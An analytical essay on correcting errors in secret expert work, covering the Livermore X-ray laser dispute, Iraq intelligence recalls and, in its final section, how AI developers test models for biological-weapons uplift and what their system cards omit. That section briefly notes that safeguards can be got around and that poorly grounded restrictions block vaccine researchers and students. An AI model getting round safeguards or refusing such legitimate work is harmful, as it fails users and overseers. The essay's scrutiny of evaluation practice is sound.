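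It is still unclear how wrong the Livermore results were. Some published accounts claim that the reviews left no conclusive evidence that the laser had ever worked. But GAO interviewed the critics named in the press and reported that none of them doubted it had produced laser light. The auditors agreed with the Department of Energy that the instrument had no "design flaw", but could not make their reasons public. They also confirmed that earlier calculations of the laser's power had been inaccurate.

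The dispute became public in November 1985. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Shadow Over 'Star Wars'* complained that Livermore was preparing a $30 million test instead of waiting six months to a year for a better instrument. Thirty members of Congress asked for a delay, according to the newspaper's *30 Members of Congress Urge Delay of 'Star Wars' Laser Test*, but the Pentagon refused. GAO later judged that a delay had been unnecessary, since Livermore understood the measurement problem much better by then and had reconfigured some of its equipment.

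### Roy Woodruff's unsent letters

Roy Woodruff, the Livermore manager responsible for the X-ray laser, thought Teller and a colleague, Lowell Wood, were overselling it. Six days after the December 1983 test, Teller wrote to George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, that the measurements were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. In a draft correction, Woodruff called the agreement only "qualitative" and wrote that many questions about the physics remained open.

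Roger Batzel, Livermore's director, preferred that Woodruff not send it. He thought Keyworth, a physicist, would understand the claims correctly and knew Teller was a "technical optimist".

Woodruff drafted another letter after Teller wrote to Nitze. He thought a weapon close to the one Teller described was "not impossible, but very unlikely". In the draft, he estimated that even the original Excalibur goal would need about $150 million a year. Batzel told GAO that he had no problem with the scientific comments, but he did not want Woodruff to discuss budgets with an arms negotiator. He asked Woodruff to make his case in person instead.

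| Official | What he had heard | Woodruff's written correction | Woodruff's chance to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Keyworth, science adviser | The laser was ready for engineering | Unsent, though he later sent a general memo | A brief meeting |
| Paul Nitze, arms negotiator | One laser might destroy the Soviet land-based missile force | Unsent | A two-hour briefing |
| Robert McFarlane, national security adviser | Super-Excalibur might be possible within a few years | None, because Woodruff expected Batzel to object | None |
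| William Casey, head of the CIA | Tests had produced a specific amount of laser energy and reached a specific efficiency | None that GAO reported | None, because he could not arrange a meeting |

Woodruff met with Nitze instead of sending a letter and left him nothing in writing, so anyone who later consulted Nitze's files could have found Teller's claims without Woodruff's reply. George Dacey, a physicist who investigated the affair for the Department of Energy, thought Batzel had acted within his authority but acknowledged that the record would have been more complete if Woodruff had been able to document his views more fully.

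Casey's case was worse because some of his information was out of date. Wood briefed him in April 1985 using test results that Livermore found to be incorrect and revised that summer. GAO reports that Livermore gave the revised data to the Pentagon's missile defence office in July, but unnamed officials told the press that the July presentation had used the old charts. Nobody can tell which account is right without seeing the classified slides.

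In February 1986, more than a year after Nitze had received the claim about a desk-sized weapon, a House committee got it corrected by asking Batzel whether any quantitative data supported it. He replied that there were none. The government abandoned the X-ray laser in the early 1990s without producing a weapon.

### What GAO found in 1988

Woodruff resigned his post in October 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *Research Scientist Resigns Administrative Post at Weapons Lab* quotes him as saying his resignation was "absolutely unconnected" with a critical article in *Science*. In 1987 he filed a grievance alleging Batzel had retaliated against him. After his charges became public that October, Representative George Brown asked GAO to investigate.

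GAO found that Livermore's official representatives, including Woodruff, had made claims similar to most of those he criticized. In January 1984, about two weeks after drafting his first correction, Woodruff wrote that two of the three measurements were "in excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. He had also managed to speak to two of the four officials. The Livermore scientists GAO interviewed disagreed about how accurate the disputed statements were.

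These findings weaken Woodruff's complaint, but they do not show that Teller and Wood were right. GAO compared their statements with the laboratory's official ones and did not try to establish whether either side's information was correct. If Teller and the official representatives had relied on the same faulty measurements, their statements would have matched anyway. Senator Allen had made a similar check for consistency when he compared Ford's and Bolton's statements about Cuba.

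The Department of Energy's investigations had a different limitation. Officials who had received the presentations told John Foster, the second investigator, that they had not been misled, but people often cannot tell when a confident expert has misled them. Foster was a former director of Livermore, and Dacey was a former president of Sandia. Representative Pete Stark later pressed GAO to retract its report, which a congressman had called "inaccurate, misleading, and biased". GAO stood by its conclusions, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989).

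### The 2015 study

The National Academies' study looked at whether the laboratories were still checking each other properly more than twenty years after the last American nuclear test. The Department of Energy, which funds the laboratories, paid for the study. The committee judged peer review at all three laboratories "healthy and robust", but was much more worried about design competition.

There had been no full competition to design a nuclear explosive since 1992, which the committee defined as one that ran from a new idea to an engineering prototype, without a nuclear explosion. Recent studies had exercised skills in analysis and computer modelling, but nobody had built the resulting designs. The committee expected that in a decade or so no staff would have hands-on experience of designing and testing nuclear weapons. This could weaken review as well as design, because people who have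 never seen a test contradict their predictions may trust their models too much.

The committee also criticized the Reliable Replacement Warhead study of the mid-2000s. Teams from the two design laboratories produced innovative designs, but their experts could not review each other's ideas before the formal presentations to the government. As a result, potential customers saw designs that the best-qualified critics had not been able to challenge. The process also left deep resentment.

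The committee made four main recommendations:

- Los Alamos and Livermore should write short guidance on when and how to conduct reviews, and Sandia should use more outside experts.
- The two design laboratories should keep independent design capabilities and different methods, and Sandia should set up competing teams for its most important problems.
- The government should publish requirements and selection criteria to competitors before work begins, and let them review each other's designs and answer criticism before presenting the results.
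- The laboratories should compete to design, build and test prototypes without nuclear explosions, on the understanding that these would never enter the stockpile.

### Costs and shared interests

Two laboratories cost more than one because they employ people to do similar work and their hundreds of reviews take up a lot of staff time. The government can justify the expense for nuclear weapons, since an undetected fault could affect hundreds of warheads, but few other subjects receive that much money.

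The laboratories also compete for budgets. Another of The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* describes how Los Alamos and its industrial partner beat Livermore to a $500 million missile defence project after a ten-year contest over a different kind of laser. Such competition gives a laboratory good reason to look for its rival's mistakes, but may also tempt it to exaggerate them. In the X-ray dispute, the criticism from Los Alamos was more convincing because Los Alamos had made its own measurements and reviewers at Livermore also found problems.

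On other questions the laboratories have the same interests. Both depend on the government continuing to believe that it needs nuclear weapons, so they are less likely to challenge claims that would bring both more work. The University of California ran both laboratories in the 1980s, and they share a government sponsor. Staff now often move between them, and officials have encouraged them to share computer codes. The National Academies committee reported concerns that this might reduce their independence. Sharing a code makes it easier to compare results but lets one programming error affect both laboratories.

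### Whether the arrangement would work for biology

Los Alamos and Livermore can compare their models with the records of more than 1,000 American nuclear tests. Biologists can measure whether a vaccine protects an animal, but they have very few real attacks to check an estimate of human deaths against. Even after the Sverdlovsk outbreak, scientists could not agree whether milligrams or pounds of anthrax had escaped. Two biological laboratories could both be wrong about such estimates for decades without finding out. For narrower questions, such as whether a sample contains a toxin, somebody can give both laboratories samples with known contents and see which gets them right.

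Rivals also need comparable expertise to check each other's work well. No outside counterpart can match Sandia's full range of work, and the committee found that Sandia's reviews of parts only occasionally included technical experts from elsewhere. The biodefence centre at Fort Detrick is in a similar position. Knowledge of microbes, aerosols, vaccine production and terrorism is spread among universities, companies and government agencies, so a second complete centre would be hard to staff. An agency could instead choose different reviewers for each question. They might be more independent than a permanent rival, but they would need time to learn the classified background.

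Access depends partly on policy. The nuclear laboratories can review each other's work because both can see the relevant designs and test data. A second biological laboratory would need similar access, including to information about sources when a judgement depends on an informant. Otherwise its scientists could be in the same position as Brian Jones's staff, who could not read the report that supposedly answered their objections.

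The nuclear laboratories have also lasted long enough to learn from their mistakes, unlike Team B, which disbanded after its report. They can also give evidence to other reviewers, as they did when JASON checked their research on ageing plutonium. A government could set up permanent biological laboratories, but without regular feedback they might only become more attached to their opinions.

Duplication is more dangerous in biology. A second computer model of a warhead mostly costs money, whereas a second experiment on a dangerous microbe creates another chance of an accident. If each of two laboratories has a 1% chance of an accidental infection in a given year, the chance of at least one is about 2%. The second laboratory also needs its own samples and skilled staff, which creates more opportunities for an insider to steal or misuse the samples.

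Laboratories could do much useful checking without a second dangerous experiment. Two teams could analyse the same data separately, repeat a test with a harmless substitute, or divide an existing sample, as the US Army and Porton Down did with the yellow powder from Laos. The rule on the annual letters would be even easier to copy. A government could let the heads of two biological laboratories each send a written assessment to the same minister, and forbid officials to change either one.

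## Delivering a correction inside a secret system

Roy Woodruff knew what Teller had told the arms negotiator Paul Nitze about the X-ray laser, so he knew whose information needed correcting. With most intelligence errors, nobody can be so sure who was misinformed. By the time an agency discovers that an informant lied, analysts may have used his report in a dozen papers and officials may have repeated the claims in briefings and speeches, so finding the error does not correct all the judgements that relied on it.

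When a journal retracts a paper, as *Science* did with the arsenic study, it marks the paper with a notice that any reader who looks it up can find, though scientists sometimes cite retracted work anyway. An intelligence agency withdraws a report that has proved unreliable by issuing a formal notice called a recall. It can send the recall to everyone who received the original report, but it has no full list of the people who later read the claim in someone else's work.

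Suppose a correction to a report gets through 80% of the time at each step. It will reach 80% of the analysts who used the report, 64% of the people who read those analysts' papers, and only 51% of the ministers those readers briefed.

### Three informants and a forgery

In *Case Study*, the Silberman-Robb Commission traced what happened to the American reports on Iraq's mobile laboratories after their sources fell into doubt. One informant had come through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. In May 2002 Defense HUMINT, which had distributed his single report, issued a notice that he was a fabricator, but it did not recall the report or attach the notice to the electronic copy. Analysts had to remember the warning and recognise the report as his, which was not always possible from the text.

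They began using it again in July, and it contributed to the October NIE and to Colin Powell's speech at the United Nations. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check the speech but said nothing, because he did not realise that the claim under discussion came from the same man.

A second informant took back his story in October 2003. Defense HUMINT circulated his denial as a new report, but never recalled or corrected the original from June 2001. An analyst searching the files could therefore find the claim without finding the denial.

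Curveball's reports took longer to withdraw than the evidence required. By the end of October 2003, CIA analysts checking his story in Iraq had concluded that it was "all false". By January 2004, the CIA had travel records showing that he was abroad when he claimed to have been working on the programme. American officers finally questioned him in March, and he could not explain the wall across the trucks' supposed route. His reports were recalled in May, about seven months after the analysts reached their conclusion.

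The CIA's inspector general gave three main reasons for the slow retreat: senior managers wanted the Iraq Survey Group to finish its work first, the agency was still trying to meet Curveball, and its analysts disagreed. Analysts also told the commission that managers worried about how a retreat would look to agency leaders and policymakers.

The CIA acted faster on reports that Iraq had agreed to buy uranium from Niger. The reports relied on documents that international inspectors recognised as forgeries soon after receiving copies. One document referred to Wednesday 7 July 2000, which was a Friday. The CIA recalled its three reports in early April 2003. In June its analysts told the director that, without those reports, they no longer had enough evidence to conclude that Iraq had sought uranium abroad. A recall alone does not require analysts to reconsider their judgement, but they did so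 in this case. However, the CIA could have examined the documents in October 2002, and it recalled the reports only after the invasion had taken place.

### The withdrawn British report

The secret report that Brian Jones's staff could not read went wrong in a similar way. After the war, SIS interviewed the man who had supposedly supplied the information, and he denied having done so. SIS withdrew the report on 29 July 2003, along with another from the same chain of sources. The Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003* (2016) sets out who heard about the withdrawal.

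| Who | What SIS told them in July 2003 | When they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Straw, foreign secretary | Sent a memorandum to his office | September 2003, when SIS asked to show the reports to a parliamentary committee |
| Geoff Hoon, defence secretary | Sent a memorandum to his office | 2004, through the Butler Review |
| Tony Blair, prime minister | Nothing | 2004, through the Butler Review |
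| Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee | Sir Richard Dearlove told its members in person | July 2003 |

Dearlove, who ran SIS, had personally briefed Blair on the original report. One SIS officer guessed that a colleague had thought the prime minister's office would not be interested in the withdrawal, since such notices "are not the sort of thing ministers get up early to read". Even ministers whose offices received the memorandum did not learn of it at once.

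The memorandum also softened the correction by stating that the withdrawal did "not necessarily invalidate" the reports' contents. This was logically sound but gave the reader no advice about what to believe instead. The next day Dearlove wrote to Blair that he was confident the pre-war intelligence picture "will be proved correct". According to the Iraq Inquiry, neither his letter nor the annual report that came with it mentioned any doubts about the intelligence.

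Baroness Symons, a minister, later told the House of Lords that Dearlove had informed the committee of the withdrawal on condition that its report did not mention it, because SIS was still investigating the chain of sources (Hansard, 2004). The committee's September report endorsed the decision to rely on the secret intelligence, so a reader would have assumed that SIS still stood by it. SIS had also not told the Hutton inquiry, which was examining the death of the government weapons expert David Kelly, about the withdrawal.

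The investigation may have needed protection, but a statement that SIS had withdrawn a report would not have identified anyone. The committee could also have left out its endorsement.

### When each judgement survives on the others

In June 2004 SIS found reason to doubt the source of the claim that Iraq could use some weapons within 45 minutes. This time it told the prime minister's office, and Blair asked for a damage assessment. Within two weeks Tim Dowse, who headed the staff that drafted British assessments, identified six papers that drew on the source. So it was possible to trace where a bad report had been used, at least when the set of papers was small and the prime minister had asked.

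Dowse concluded that the main judgements could stand because they also rested on other intelligence. In early July he still saw no reason to revise anything except the 45-minute claim. A week later the Butler Review reported serious doubts about three sources.

Checking sources one at a time can produce this result. If a judgement rests on four weak sources, it can seem sound without any one of them, because the analyst can always point to the other three. After a recall, the analyst should instead remove everything in doubt at once and ask whether the remaining evidence would have justified the judgement.

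A recall may not bind an ally either. In June 2004, after the CIA recalled Curveball's reports, a senior SIS officer thought it "premature to conclude" that everything from him was worthless.

### The captured trailers

In April and May 2003, coalition forces acquired two trailers in northern Iraq that resembled Curveball's mobile laboratories. In *Coalition Forces Have Iraqi Mobile Bioweapons Facility*, Rhem (2003) quotes Stephen Cambone, a senior Pentagon official, as saying that American and British experts could see no purpose for the first trailer except making biological weapons.

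Nine technical experts then inspected both trailers in Baghdad on 25 and 26 May. They concluded that the trailers could not serve as a biological production plant as they stood, and that the design suggested they were for producing a gas by chemical reaction. Their full account, since declassified, is the Jefferson Project's *Technical Engineering Exploitation Report of Iraqi Suspect BW-Associated Trailers* (2003). The experts sent a summary of their findings on 27 May. On 28 May the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency published the opposite conclusion in *Iraqi Mobile Biological Warfare Agent Production Plants* (2003).

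| Evidence | The engineers' view | The CIA and DIA's view |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment for collecting gas | Consistent with making gas; a day's biological run would fill about 160 cylinders, five at a time | A sign that Iraq was hiding the exhaust from weapons production |
| Iraqi officials' claim that the trailers made hydrogen for weather balloons | Hydrogen production was possible, with a serious risk of explosion | Possible but inefficient, and a plausible cover story |
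| No trace of biological agents | Not part of their reasoning | Expected, because Iraq had probably cleaned the vehicle |
| Curveball's description | Not part of their reasoning | A main reason for being "confident" |

The engineers acknowledged that someone could modify the equipment to grow microbes, though inefficiently, but pointed out that this was true of "virtually any empty vessel". The agencies also had some contrary evidence from early samples, which contained chemicals that the agencies thought did not fit hydrogen production.

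The agencies' argument was partly circular. Curveball had recognised the trailers from photographs, so they used him to identify the trailers and then treated them as support for his story. The agencies also cited three other informants. One was a defector from Iraqi intelligence, and a comparison with the commission's list suggests he was the man Defense HUMINT had declared a fabricator a year earlier.

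On 29 May President Bush said, "We have found the weapons of mass destruction." The public did not hear about the engineers' findings until April 2006, when Warrick described them in the Washington Post article *Bush’s WMD claim belied report*. He wrote that officials shelved the findings and kept making the claim in public for nearly a year. A DIA spokesman replied that the agency had not ignored or suppressed the work and had passed it to the Iraq Survey Group, which concluded in September 2004 that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

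Two teams of military experts had seen the trailers earlier and judged them to be weapons laboratories, so officials in Washington had conflicting advice. The engineers' summary also arrived only a day before the CIA and DIA published their paper on 28 May. That might excuse the paper, but not the failure to correct it over the following months.

The engineers wrote in their preface that their report was "NOT an intelligence assessment" and did not represent any agency's position. Another team would combine their findings with intelligence about Iraq's intentions and possible deception. This division of work made sense because engineers can establish what a machine does but not what its owner intends. But it meant their findings did not count as a formal dissent, which the agencies might have had to answer.

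Publishing the paper at least exposed the agencies' reasoning to criticism. The Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group, objected that the agencies had inferred a weapons purpose largely by ruling out other explanations. If outside critics had had the engineers' report, they could have shown that one of those explanations was still plausible.

### Registers and mandatory recalls

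A source register would list the reports behind every finished paper and give each informant a number. An analyst could then see that five reports came from source 17 without learning who he was, and a recall could go automatically to the readers of every paper that used those reports. The list matching numbers to names would need separate protection, and no register could record everything officials said in conversation.

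After the war, Defense HUMINT began reissuing a fabricator's reports with the warning attached, and the CIA's director started work on common procedures for all the agencies. But in 2005 the commission found that the agencies still could not trace electronically which papers and briefings relied on which sources.

A rule requiring agencies to recall discredited reports would give managers less room to delay. It could also cause them to withdraw accurate reports too quickly, which was part of the CIA's worry about Curveball. A two-stage notice would reduce that risk. The agency would warn all readers as soon as it had serious doubts, then either recall the report or lift the warning by a fixed date. With such a notice, CIA managers could have warned readers about Curveball while they waited for the Iraq Survey Group.

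### Dissent channels, inspectors and inquiries

In its 2005 reply to the Committee of Privy Counsellors, the British government announced that defence intelligence staff now had a designated officer to whom they could take professional concerns, including dissent. It also announced:

- a procedure for showing sensitive reports to more experts when necessary;
- a senior SIS officer working full-time on the quality of reporting and the evaluation of sources;
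- a permanent team to challenge draft assessments;
- an instruction to review past judgements whenever staff drafted a new assessment.

The first measure on the list comes closest to solving Jones's problem. The last measure would catch an old error only when someone wrote about the subject again. The reply described plans and new rules, so it is not evidence that they worked.

A dissent channel also depends on people believing they can use it safely. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) argues that firings and lost security clearances are teaching American intelligence staff to keep quiet.

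Inspectors general can read an agency's files and question its staff, so the CIA's inspector general could explain why the retreat from Curveball was slow, but only afterwards. An inspector could do more by regularly choosing a few recalled reports and checking whether every paper that used them now carries a correction.

Outside inquiries need the right to publish as well as access to secret material. The parliamentary committee knew about the British withdrawal but agreed not to mention it, while the Butler Review was able to make it public. Inquiries can also be slow. The Iraq Inquiry, which established who had received the withdrawal notice, published its 2.6-million-word report seven years after its launch (Foster, 2016, *Chilcot Iraq report*).

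Timed declassification lets historians check old judgements, but it usually comes too late to help the people who relied on them. The cover of the engineers' report on the trailers gave no release date, only the code X1, which officials used to exempt documents from the usual ten-year limit. Much of the report described pipes, wiring and valves that Iraqis had assembled themselves. The government could have released those passages within weeks and withheld anything that revealed intelligence methods.

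### American standards and the 2026 retractions

US agencies now work under two main directives on analysis. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to be objective and independent of political considerations. They must also describe the quality of their sources, express uncertainty, consider alternatives, and explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones. Directive 206 requires them to cite their sources. These rules should make it easier to trace a bad report, but a citation alone does not alert anyone when its source proves unreliable.

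There is little public evidence of how well agencies comply. In February 2026 the CIA announced that it was retracting or substantially revising 19 papers that had failed to meet its standards. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, successor to the board that had pressed for Team B, had picked them out from hundreds written over the previous decade, and an internal review led by the CIA's deputy director agreed (Lyngaas 2026, *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards*). The board reviewed about 300 papers, according to PJ Media's *Biased Spies* (2026), a conservative account.

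That would be about 6%, but it is not an error rate, because the CIA objected to political bias, poor sourcing and unsuitable topics, not to predictions that had proved false. The Independent's *Trump’s CIA withdraws intel reports on white nationalism and LGBT+ issues* quotes Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, as warning that a politically appointed body appeared to be "dictating what analysis is acceptable".

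If the CIA is right, its standards failed to stop 19 papers, one of which stood for eleven years, but if Warner is right, officials are using those standards to remove analysis they dislike. The CIA has published three of the papers, so outsiders can judge only those.

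## What AI developers withhold from biological risk evaluations

AI developers are more open about their threat assessments than intelligence agencies are. They usually publish a system card with each major model, which describes how they tested the model and what they concluded about its dangers. Some system cards run to 150 pages, but even these can omit the few figures a critic needs.

Among AI developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish the most about biological risk. They build the large language models behind the chatbots Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Their main concern is uplift, especially whether a model could supply expertise that an attacker lacks.

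### How developers test for biological risk

The most common test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that a computer can usually mark. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed such tests for Epoch AI, a research organisation, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They report that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on the test's questions in their own specialties, while the best model at the time scored 43.8%.

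A high benchmark score does not show how much a model would help someone in a real laboratory. Ho and Berg argue that a poor score is reassuring but a good one is ambiguous. ProtocolQA, for example, tests whether models can find errors planted in published procedures, but an attacker could look up the correct version.

An agent task gives the model software tools and a goal that takes many steps to reach. In red-teaming, specialists question the model as an attacker might and judge how useful its answers are. A controlled uplift study compares people who have the model with people who do not.

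Uplift studies are slow and expensive, and few developers run them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists seven developers and credits only Anthropic with an uplift study, though OpenAI had run one with an earlier model. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other group also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans using a detailed scoring guide, which Anthropic did not publish.

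One person's score can change the average a lot in groups this small. If one member of a group of eight scores 80 instead of 20, the average rises by 7.5 points.

### From results to safeguards

Developers define their danger thresholds in words. According to the definition that the technology site BGR quoted in 2025, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it could give "meaningful assistance to novice actors with basic relevant training". Anthropic has two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare expertise needed to design novel ones.

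A developer that thinks a model may have crossed a threshold adds safeguards or limits who can use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September model describes two versions with different levels of safeguards, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, will not perform certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

No published formula connects the test scores to the decision. In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter protections because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. In June 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but *Claude Fable 5*, its system card, described this as "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of another Anthropic card, the company's 2026 policy puts less emphasis on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on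 overall risk assessments.

An overall assessment may be wiser than a rigid rule, since no single test deserves much trust, but it makes errors harder to find because readers cannot tell which result decided the conclusion. Anthropic considered the uplift from a smaller model, Sonnet 5, "limited" for people who otherwise could not develop biological weapons, and was unsure how much the model might speed up people with expertise. This states the uncertainty fairly, but "limited" could describe many different amounts of uplift.

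Anthropic also bases some conclusions on comparisons between models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Comparing models saves work, but any mistake about the stronger model may carry over to the weaker one.

### What three system cards left out

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its checklist has 28 criteria in six groups:

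- how the test relates to a threat;
- how its authors built and graded it;
- how the developer drew out the model's abilities;
- how well the model performed;
- how well people or another comparison performed;
- how the developer interpreted the results.

STREAM covers benchmarks for chemical and biological risks, and it grades how well a developer reports a test rather than the quality of the test itself. A developer could therefore get full marks for clearly describing a bad test, but readers would at least be able to see what was wrong with it.

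Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three system cards from spring 2025: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these cards partly because the three were among the most detailed available. At least one card fully met eight of the 23 criteria in their tally, at least one partly met another eight, and none met the remaining seven.

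Reporting on individual tests was less complete than that total suggests. The o3 card at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. The Opus 4 card met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini card at most 5 of 19.

None of the three included an example question, a full account of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete statement of what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Without that statement, it is hard to say that a developer was wrong, just as it was hard to say that the vague forecasts of a Libyan warhead were wrong.

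All three assessors had helped write the standard, so they knew how to apply it but were less likely to notice its faults. They published their reasons and let the companies object before finishing. They also refer to the criterion on example questions by three different numbers. Any reader can catch this mistake because they printed the checklist.

Later system cards have drawn similar complaints. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, complained in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Anthropic's card for that model and Google's shorter account of Gemini 3 Pro both described tests without giving the results, though he welcomed the length of Anthropic's card.

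### Why a missing baseline matters

A baseline is the result people achieve without the model. Suppose a developer reports that its model doubled the rate at which novices completed a dangerous task. The first two rows of this table both fit that statement. All the figures are invented.

| Success without the model | Success with the model | Ratio | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
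| 0.1% | 0.2% | 2 | 1 |
| 40% | 80% | 2 | 400 |
| 25% | 100% | 4 | 750 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 9 |

A reader who knows only the ratio cannot tell whether there would be one extra success per thousand attempts or 400. Even one would be serious if each success could start an epidemic, but a government would respond differently to 400. The Department of Homeland Security created a similar problem in 2006, when it expressed the risk from each biological agent only relative to the others.

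The last two rows show that a threshold based on a ratio can err in both directions. If a developer restricts any model that multiplies the success rate by five, it will allow the model that lets everyone succeed and restrict the one with which 99% of people still fail.

Ho and Berg found a possible error in the system card for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's threshold for "significant additional risk" in its uplift study was a fivefold improvement over the control group, which scored 25%. Meeting that threshold would require a score of 125%, which is impossible if scores stop at 100%. The threshold would make sense if scores could go higher, but Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores.

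The card also gave the threshold as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without a formula. Ho and Berg worked out that 0.8 fits if Anthropic divided the difference between the groups' scores by the assisted group's score, since (125 − 25) ÷ 125 = 0.8. They could raise the problem only because Anthropic had published the 25% baseline. They found no clear thresholds for individual tests from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. At the time, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not disclosed whether they had run biological evaluations.

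Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model had beaten them on three of six tests and might have matched them on the rest. The comparison favors the model on one test, because the experts had taken a harder version of it.

### How test conditions can mislead

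OpenAI's card for o3 reported that the model scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the same as its predecessor, o1. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, which made the test, later recommended a harder version in which a model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden the improvement, so a reader of the card could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

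McCaslin and colleagues warn that a developer may report only results from a model with its safeguards switched on. The model will then look less dangerous than it would be if somebody got around the safeguards.

A model may also do badly because testers gave it too little time or computing power. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, raised this concern about an agent task in which the model designs RNA sequences. Anthropic gave the model two hours with its tools and one million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), while human participants had two to three hours. The reviewers priced the tokens at $50 and a scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the people had received two to ten times as many resources as the model.

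On those prices alone the ratio would be 6 to 15, although the model also used an expensive processor. Money is a rough way to compare a person with a machine, but the reviewers sensibly asked Anthropic to show how the score changes when the model gets a larger budget. They also noted that the finding relied heavily on perhaps fewer than ten experts, three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. They still agreed with Anthropic that the model probably fell short of CB-2.

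Errors can also lead to needless restriction. A grader may reward a plan that reads well but would fail in practice, or a benchmark may test textbook knowledge that an attacker could find anyway. The developer then blocks requests from vaccine researchers and students without stopping anyone dangerous. A restriction can still be reasonable when the evidence for it is weak. Ho and Berg, for example, thought Anthropic was largely right to add safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution.

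A developer's incentives do not show whether it is more likely to understate or overstate its model's biological abilities. Ho and Berg point out that a company may underreport them to avoid the cost and friction of safeguards. But a frightening result can also make a model look powerful, which gives the company a reason to overstate them.

Developers who publish their methods can also correct them in public. The Opus 4.8 card first said that one test had a limit of one million tokens, and six days after its release Anthropic changed this to "an unlimited token budget". In September OpenAI (2026) added a dated note to the card for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, saying it had updated some alignment tests. These tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Readers who relied on the old text can see what changed, which was often impossible for officials who had read Curveball's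 reports.

### A trial that outsiders can check

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published a far more detailed study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the programs that normally block dangerous requests.

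Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that model the laboratory work of making a virus. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

This result does not prove that AI gave no uplift. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had little statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect). If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. By a standard calculation, raising that chance to 80% would have required more than 300 people in each group.

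The choice of outcome also matters. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference. That comparison is less reliable because people who drop out of one group may differ from those who drop out of the other.

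Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and found that more of the AI group had completed 21 of them. In a statistical model fitted after the trial, the estimated improvement on a typical task was about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A company could have published only the main outcome to reassure people, or only the 80% and 63% to alarm them. Because Hong and colleagues had registered the main outcome in advance, readers know to treat it as the principal result.

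They also disclosed changes to the rules. On the second day, they introduced an easier standard for moving on from the first task because so few people were passing it. They changed a threshold for virus production after the trial had ended, but before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI. Readers can therefore see that the researchers did not make this change to favour one group, even if some dislike it.

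The trial's result applies only to the 2025 models it tested. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended. By September 2026 Anthropic was treating several newer models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, and the trial cannot refute that assessment. Many participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of those with access to AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse.

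Growing cells depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skills that people usually learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the trial's internet-only group managed it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, so the trial does not show that novices could do it alone elsewhere.

### Rules for deciding what to publish

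Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. A test question may contain a dangerous fact, and a successful prompt may show an attacker how to get past the safeguards. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, reports that al-Qaeda's deputy leader began an anthrax project after studying Western biomedical publications, though the planned large-scale release never happened. Questions that leak into training data also stop being a fair test, because a later model may have memorised the answers.

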